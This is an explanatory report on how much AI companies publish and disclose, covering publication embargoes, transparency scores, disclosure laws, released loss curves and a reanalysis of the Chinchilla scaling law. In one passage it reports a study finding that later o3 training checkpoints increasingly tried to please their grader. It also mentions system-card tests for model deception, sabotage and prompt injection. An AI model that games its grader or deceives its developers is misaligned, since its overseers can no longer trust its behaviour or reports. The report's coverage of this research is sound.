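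Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. Senior executives rarely rank their motives so openly, and his answer is better evidence of their relative importance than the report's own wording, which lists both without ranking them.

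### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Google made a similar change around the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2023 Google combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times published the fullest account of DeepMind's new publication review (the internal process for approving, delaying or blocking papers). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according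 to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

DeepMind blocked some papers completely. Its managers were reluctant to publish results that made Gemini, Google's main family of models, look worse than competitors' models. *Shifting Tides*, joshuaberkowitz.us' summary of the newspaper's report, says they also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, possibly to avoid seeming hostile to OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also notes that the review could stop findings that were awkward for Google or OpenAI.

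One scientist told the newspaper that being unable to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher, and some scientists left because of it, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The same article reports that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today.

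DeepMind did not deny that the rules had changed, but said the new process helped researchers because they learned early which work they could publish and didn't waste effort on the rest. It pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year. For security flaws, it said it followed a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company time to fix a problem before the public learns of it.

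The last part of this reply is reasonable as a general policy. DeepMind researchers had already followed it in 2023, when they and university colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output pieces of its training data. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and published. But responsible disclosure only justifies delaying a paper while someone repairs the flaw, not blocking it for good. It also can't explain why DeepMind would hold back an unfavourable comparison between Gemini and GPT-4.

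The figure of hundreds of papers a year also doesn't show that DeepMind is as open as it was, because a laboratory could publish as many papers as before while withholding the ten that other researchers would most like to read. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether this is happening, because the company does not publish a list of delayed or blocked papers. The accounts of the embargo all depend on one newspaper's anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company and may have been unhappy with it. Still, the newspaper had seven sources, which is a fair number, and DeepMind's reply is consistent with their main points.

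Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind gave away the code for its second version in 2021. The company had already been more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which it described in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, while a sister company was using the system to develop drugs. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November and made the weights available to academics on request for non-commercial work.

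### Where Meta, OpenAI and Google stand in 2026

Meta changed course most visibly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because selling access to models was not its business. He hoped Llama would become an industry standard, so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed system. In a report that month, Meta disclosed the size (405 billion parameters) and training compute (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) of the largest Llama 3 model.

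Meta broke with this strategy in April 2026 by releasing Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Zuckerberg still argues for openness, and in August he published a manifesto for open-source AI when Meta released another model, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). But in September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

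European law gives Meta little reason to release its best models openly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its documentation rules, which could save Meta some paperwork if it released a small model openly, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

OpenAI has kept its leading models closed since GPT-3. It did release the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and it still publishes safety research.

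Google likewise keeps Gemini closed but releases the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models. It has also moved researchers away from the science that made DeepMind famous. Google reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors in the year to July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, which cites the Financial Times. Reassignment does not stop scientists from publishing, but those who move to product teams will probably have less to publish and more to keep confidential.

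Some DeepMind staff also object to contract terms that restrict what they may say about the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration at the London laboratory in November 2026. The disputed clauses forbid criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google responded that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts, but the researchers want the old contracts changed too. Their request is reasonable, because a clause that a company promises not to enforce may still discourage people from speaking.

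These three companies are part of a wider trend. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the industry as a whole is withholding key information.

### The start-ups that have never led a paper

Newer companies publish even less. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues searched for papers by all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a paper. Together the companies produced about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025.

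The result depends on what counts as leading a paper. According to 许, the team counted a publication only if its first author or corresponding author (the person who answers questions about the paper) worked for the company. This left 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

The rule is sensible for identifying substantial contributors, but it misses some company work. Many AI conference papers don't name a corresponding author. If a doctoral student is the first author of such a paper and a start-up's chief scientist is the last, the study could miss the start-up's contribution. It may therefore list no papers for a company that contributed to several.

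The top 5% of companies, about 16, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more papers. The count is low partly because many of those employees work in sales, operations or product engineering, and five papers is a lot for a recent hire to have led.

Ioannidis's sample of unicorns leaves out the companies that publish most, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, because their shares trade on the stock market. Maganur and Kejriwal estimated that companies alone wrote about 9% of the papers in arXiv's AI category in 2025, around 90 times the unicorns' share. The two studies define an AI paper differently, so the ratio is rough, but most corporate papers clearly come from companies outside the sample.

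The study did not track blog posts and technical reports either. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told China Science Daily that start-ups prefer these formats because peer review is slow. He thinks that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work. This is a fair objection to counting papers, but it is a weaker defence of the companies because too few of their blog posts meet his standard.

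These figures don't show a decline either, because they describe only which companies have published. Many of the 317 may never have done any research to report, since a company can reach a $1 billion valuation by building a good sales tool on someone else's model.

Ioannidis worries that outsiders have no way to know whether the companies' claims are true. In 2015 he was among the first to question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company that later proved to be fraudulent. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with an account can try a chatbot, whereas a Theranos customer could not easily tell whether a blood test was accurate. It fits claims about energy use, training data or safety much better, because outsiders can't check those by using the product.

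### Why Chinese developers publish more

Several Chinese companies have released both weights and detailed reports for models close to the frontier. The best-known example is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 discloses that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The report also gives the chip-hours and estimated cost of the final run.

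These numbers allow outsiders to make calculations that they cannot make for GPT-4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each piece of text. For DeepSeek-V3:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported using less than a tenth of the compute Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, so readers could see that it had trained a strong model with unusually little computing. Its cost estimate of $5.6 million needs more careful reading, because DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

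DeepSeek also published a method that OpenAI had kept secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with its weights and a report describing the training method. The report also covered failed approaches, which can save other researchers months of work. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

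DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave commercial as well as cultural reasons for this policy in a 2024 interview. He argued that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage when technology changes quickly, and that openness helps attract talented people, the same reason Sutskever gave in 2016. A company trying to catch up also has fewer secrets worth protecting and more need for publicity. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese service can download the model and run it on their own machines.

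If this explanation is right, Chinese companies may publish less as they catch up and earn more. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed while releasing many others, and DeepSeek did not release the training data for V3 or R1. For now, though, Chinese developers publish in enough detail to make secrecy less useful elsewhere. An American company that withholds a method may gain only a few months before a competitor publishes something similar.

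### How to tell safety reasons from commercial ones

Safety is a serious reason to withhold some research, because nobody can take back a published paper or a released set of weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that openness was probably beneficial in the short and medium term because it spreads useful technology sooner. He thought it could later leave several developers so evenly matched that none would dare to slow down for safety.

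Publication can also help people who want to misuse AI, a risk that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find so that software companies can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this practice suits AI equally well, because some of the weaknesses AI can exploit are in society, and a quick software update can't stop people from believing convincing fake messages.

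Secrecy also has safety risks. It keeps information from independent researchers who might find a danger the developer missed, and it doesn't stop the developer from using a risky method itself. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told China Science Daily that AI research may hasten the arrival of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

An outsider can begin by asking who could use the withheld information, and for what. Instructions for getting round a model's safeguards would help criminals. A chart showing that Gemini performs worse than GPT-4 would help only Google's competitors and customers. Training methods are harder to judge. If Bostrom is right about evenly matched developers, anything that helps a competitor catch up is also a safety risk, so a company would have both commercial and safety reasons to keep those methods secret.

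Timing can also suggest why a company delays publication. OpenAI tied the release of GPT-2 to evidence about misuse. A fixed six-month embargo looks more like an attempt to keep a commercial lead, because a dangerous method doesn't become safe after six months. Delays in publishing security flaws are an exception, since the affected company may need a fixed period to fix them.

Whether a company shares information privately can also indicate why it doesn't publish it, since a developer worried only about misuse could still show its training details to governments and trusted outside evaluators. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on how to balance competition, safety and scientific value. A company that made such a promise could publish whom it consulted and what they advised.

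The most convincing evidence is a restriction that costs the company money. Sherwood News reports that in 2026 Anthropic limited the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners after the model had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave up sales and may have gained some useful publicity about the model's power, but the danger was specific and the partners could use the time to repair their software.

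Companies are less enthusiastic about restrictions that others impose. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities. According to Fortune's *AI is minting billion dollar companies faster than ever* (2026), OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI may have been right about the process, but its objection shows that a company can cite safety when it withholds technical details and still resist a safety restriction that keeps customers away. Both cases concerned access to a model, which a company can widen later, whereas it can't withdraw a published paper in the same way.

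Companies still publish safety research. The day after the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on how it planned to make highly capable AI safe. In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread while a model learns from rewards. The team came from OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and two research groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

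AI companies still publish safety research, which fits both the safety explanation and the commercial one. A company that withheld research only to protect the public would still share methods for making models safer. A company protecting its commercial interests would also have reason to publish them, because safety papers usually give competitors little they can sell and help the company recruit staff and reassure governments.

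A paper that reports a problem with the company's own model is stronger evidence of good faith. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a model that learns from graded answers starts trying to please the grader. The researchers used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. They gave each checkpoint different beliefs about what the grader wanted and observed how its behaviour changed. Later checkpoints leaned more towards what they believed the grader wanted, an uncomfortable result for a company that relies on this kind of training. OpenAI let the researchers publish the result but has not released the checkpoints, so other scientists cannot repeat the test on the same models.

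## What do companies disclose about their frontier models?

A company that releases a model chooses what to tell the public about it, whether or not its researchers write a paper. It may disclose the model's size, the sources of its training data and the results of safety tests, or little more than its price. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have compared these choices in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100.

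### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about their flagship models. Each yes earns one point. 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company therefore gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its training compute.

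One indicator is whether a company discloses how much its model cost to build. Saying only that training was expensive would not be enough to pass. IBM passed by estimating $10 million for its Granite model and breaking that down into data processing, trial runs, the final pre-training run and post-training. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to pass.

To pass another indicator, a company must publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of the model's abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition published scores from such tests, but only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs passed.

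The team asks companies to fill in a report covering every indicator. It contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven sent reports. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team wrote the reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for anything the researchers had missed. Two people then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

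Each company then received its draft scores and the reasons for them, and had a week to send a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into the exchange.

A company can also earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. If it trained its model in another firm's data centre and doesn't know how much electricity the training used, it can fairly earn the point by saying so and naming the firm.

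Kevin Klyman, one of the Index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this on its first page and adds that the team had finalised all the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### The December 2025 scores

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The exact figure is 40.69, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web summary, rounds to 41.)

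| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The average fell partly because the list of companies changed. The four newcomers averaged about 22 points, while the five developers that left the Index after 2024 had averaged about 63. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from 55 to 49. Much of that drop came from Mistral, and the average for the other eight fell from 55 to 53.

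The questions changed too. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team adapted the other 36 from earlier ones. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in post-training. A company could therefore publish the same information as before and still lose points. Mistral and Anthropic had also written their own reports in 2024 but did not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

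Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and they have evidence that doesn't depend on the averages. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM.

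The Index is good evidence that most companies disclose little and that some disclose less than they used to. It is much weaker evidence that disclosure in general fell by 17 or 18 points.

Wan and colleagues think a company's own choices explain most of the variation in disclosure. IBM passed all 34 indicators on what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney passed none, although all three work in the same industry. But IBM's model cost about $10 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading system, and IBM is not competing to have the most capable model. Its score shows that a company can disclose everything these indicators cover, but OpenAI or Google would give up more by doing the same.

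The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, was still using the 2025 results in November 2026. Other researchers have reused the questions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of them to the pre-training of 41 models or groups of models, to see whether developers keep disclosing the same facts from one release to the next.

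### Different companies withhold different things

The total scores don't show how companies that keep their models closed differ from those that release weights. This table shows how many points six companies earned in five of the Index's categories.

| Company | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards in the model (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
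| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic said a fair amount about dangers and safeguards but almost nothing about how they built their models. DeepSeek and Meta did roughly the opposite. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its size and design from the files, so a company that releases weights has little reason to keep those facts secret.

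Even companies that release open models say little about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Training code is also scarce. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without it and only four had open-source training code. The remaining 11 had code under a restrictive licence or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code.

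For several of the models that use the most resources, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Stanford HAI lists four things that the developers no longer disclose:

- the training code
- the number of parameters
- the size of the training dataset
- how long training took

These omissions distort the statistics on the field. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which could mean that models stopped growing or that the companies with the largest models stopped reporting their size. Stanford HAI thinks the reported counts probably understate the real growth.

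Compute is easier to estimate from outside. Epoch AI estimates it from a developer's hardware, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. When Epoch has neither, it can compare the model's test results with those of models whose compute it knows. This method will overestimate the compute of any company that trains more efficiently than its competitors.

### A paper from 2020 and a system card from 2026

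Companies now publish far more about safety than they did in 2020. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and such documents have since become routine at the leading American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed such risk thresholds. Eight described how they protect their weights from theft, some for the first time in response to a request from the Index.

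The change is easy to see in two documents on leading models of their time. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 is 75 pages long, and Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 200.

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters | Not given |
| Design | Number of layers and other dimensions of each version | Not given |
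| Training data | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Kinds of source, without amounts |
| Training compute | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Not given |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for each version | Not given |
| Social bias | Tests on gender, race and religion | Tests on political and social bias |
| Help with weapons or hacking | Short discussion of misuse, no tests of these abilities | Extensive tests |
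| Deception and sabotage by the model | Not covered | Extensive tests |
| Hidden instructions in web pages or files | Not covered | Tests of whether attackers can use them to take control of the model |
| Testing by outside evaluators | None reported | Described |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

A reader of the GPT-3 paper could learn a great deal about how to build a similar model but very little about whether it was safe, while the system card gives much more detail about safety than about how the model was built. This is partly because the models changed, since nobody needed to test whether GPT-3 would sabotage its developer's code, and partly because a research paper and a system card have different purposes. But Anthropic did not publish the missing details in a separate technical paper, so the public does not know them.

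In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI also measured how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. It admitted that a programming error had left some of the questions in that data, and explained that retraining the model would have cost too much. Five years later, none of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed this kind of overlap.

Safety documents are also difficult to check. Wan and colleagues found that only four companies had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders what they needed to repeat the tests. An outside review may not help readers much if the evidence stays private. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wrote that the company had redacted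 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to share its overall conclusions and to list what was missing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their perplexity figures

In late 2026 two companies released perplexity data, which they had long kept secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the loss, which is the error that scaling laws predict.

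OpenAI went first, on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to AI progress. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

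Anthropic followed on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), including these:

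| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The unreleased models may be the most useful part of the disclosure. By this measure, Anthropic had a model in August that almost matched Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and a better one in September. (机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced it in November.) Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products.

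Outsiders also used OpenAI's figures almost at once. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR, used them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The company's system cards did not contain enough information to work this out.

The two curves have serious limits as disclosures. OpenAI measured its models on private code from its own codebase, so others can't repeat the measurement. Each company also uses its own data and units, so only the curves' shapes can be compared, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude's value of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean that it is better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a value of 0.761.

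Loss also leaves out what a model learns in post-training. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's combined score from many benchmarks, GPT-4o got 127 and o1 got 142.5, according to 机器之心. Kaplan uses such cases to argue against relying on loss alone to limit AI progress. They are an equally good reason not to treat a published loss curve as a full account of a company's progress.

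Anthropic's curve shows each model's loss but not its size, training data or compute, so outsiders can't use it to fit a scaling law like the one Kaplan fitted in 2020.

Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 paper and also co-founded Anthropic, did give a partial answer on compute the same day. He said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much the company uses, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. McCandlish's statement would probably not earn a point in the Transparency Index, which scores companies on disclosing the amount of compute used for one particular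 model.

Anthropic used these figures to support a policy argument, and a curve that ends with a powerful unreleased model is also good publicity. But the company's stated reasons are easier to believe because McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would help competitors, and because the rule he used the figures to support would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

In September, Anthropic had already begun to publish some figures on its internal work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. All these disclosures are voluntary, and either company could stop making them if they became embarrassing or too useful to competitors.

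### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and two California laws in force since January 2026: SB 53, on the most powerful models, and AB 2013, on training data. The three laws differ in how much the public gets to see.

| Law | What the company must publish | What it gives only to regulators |
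|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | On request: size, design, training methods, details of the data, compute and energy use |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | The same summary | Also risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework from large developers; a report on each new model the law covers | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from large developers' internal use of models |
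| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | Nothing further |

Under the AI Act, a company must be ready to tell regulators almost everything that the GPT-3 paper told the public. Regulators have to keep this information confidential, so they can check a model without revealing to competitors how it was made. This also means that scientists can't use it to learn why one model performs better than another. Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to some information about its abilities and limits, but not to the full technical file.

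The EU requires developers to publish a fairly general summary of their training data. A developer has to name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the websites it copied from, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A developer must say whether it licensed private data, but need not name the publishers it paid. It can give the amount of text in very broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. An author could find out from the list that a developer had copied a particular website, but not whether it had used a particular book. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

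The EU AI Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send regulators a safety framework and a report on each such model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and update it every year. When they release a new model covered by the law, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or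 to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require companies to disclose a model's size, training data or compute, so it mostly makes mandatory what the leading American companies were already doing.

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to post a summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, and to say whether these contain copyrighted or personal information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all met the deadline with summaries of varying depth, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech.

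SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. If McCandlish is right about Claude, a company can now build one of the world's most capable models without reaching that threshold, and SB 53 would not require it to publish a report on the model. Anthropic, which once described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation, has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

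## Can outsiders reproduce the results?

A company can publish a long technical paper and still leave out information that other researchers need to check it. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, each published a famous scaling law. The two laws conflicted, and other researchers did not work out why until 2024.

### Bigger models or more text?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) favoured large models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), recommended increasing both by about the same factor, which would be roughly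 3.2 each for the same increase in compute.

A lot of money depended on the answer. OpenAI's formula influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable training runs at that scale.

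### The formula and what follows from it

DeepMind's team estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to fit this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's error in predicting text.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters.
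- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- A and α describe the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the extra loss from limited text.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, the compute is C ≈ 6ND. A developer who has chosen C and N can therefore afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula gives:

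L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N makes the second term smaller but the third term bigger, because less compute is left for text. At the best size the two effects cancel, so a tiny change in N leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives:

αA/N^α = βB × (6N/C)^β

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

Taking the root gives a best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Since D = C/(6N), the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the size of the model and the amount of text.

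DeepMind's other two methods did not use this formula. In one, the team compared the lowest losses along its training curves, which gave an exponent for model size of 0.50. In the other, it trained models of many sizes at nine fixed levels of compute and looked for the best size at each, which gave 0.49. The formula gave 0.46, and OpenAI's figure was 0.73. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means a model 29 times as large, while 0.50 means one ten times as large.

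### How Epoch AI found mistakes in the Chinchilla paper

DeepMind did not release the data behind its fit, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They saved the paper's PDF in a format that stores each dot as a separate shape. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 training runs, left out five with unusually high losses, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

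The last three rows of this table apply the derivation above to both sets of values. The final two use Gopher's compute of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for model size, β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 |
| Best number of parameters | 40 billion | 72 billion |
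| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is consistent with Epoch AI's fit but not with DeepMind's own. Epoch AI's exponent also agrees with the other two methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The first was in the optimiser, the program that fitted the formula by adjusting its values until further changes brought almost no improvement. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement smaller, so the program stopped too early. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors, confirmed this after Epoch AI published the first version of its analysis.

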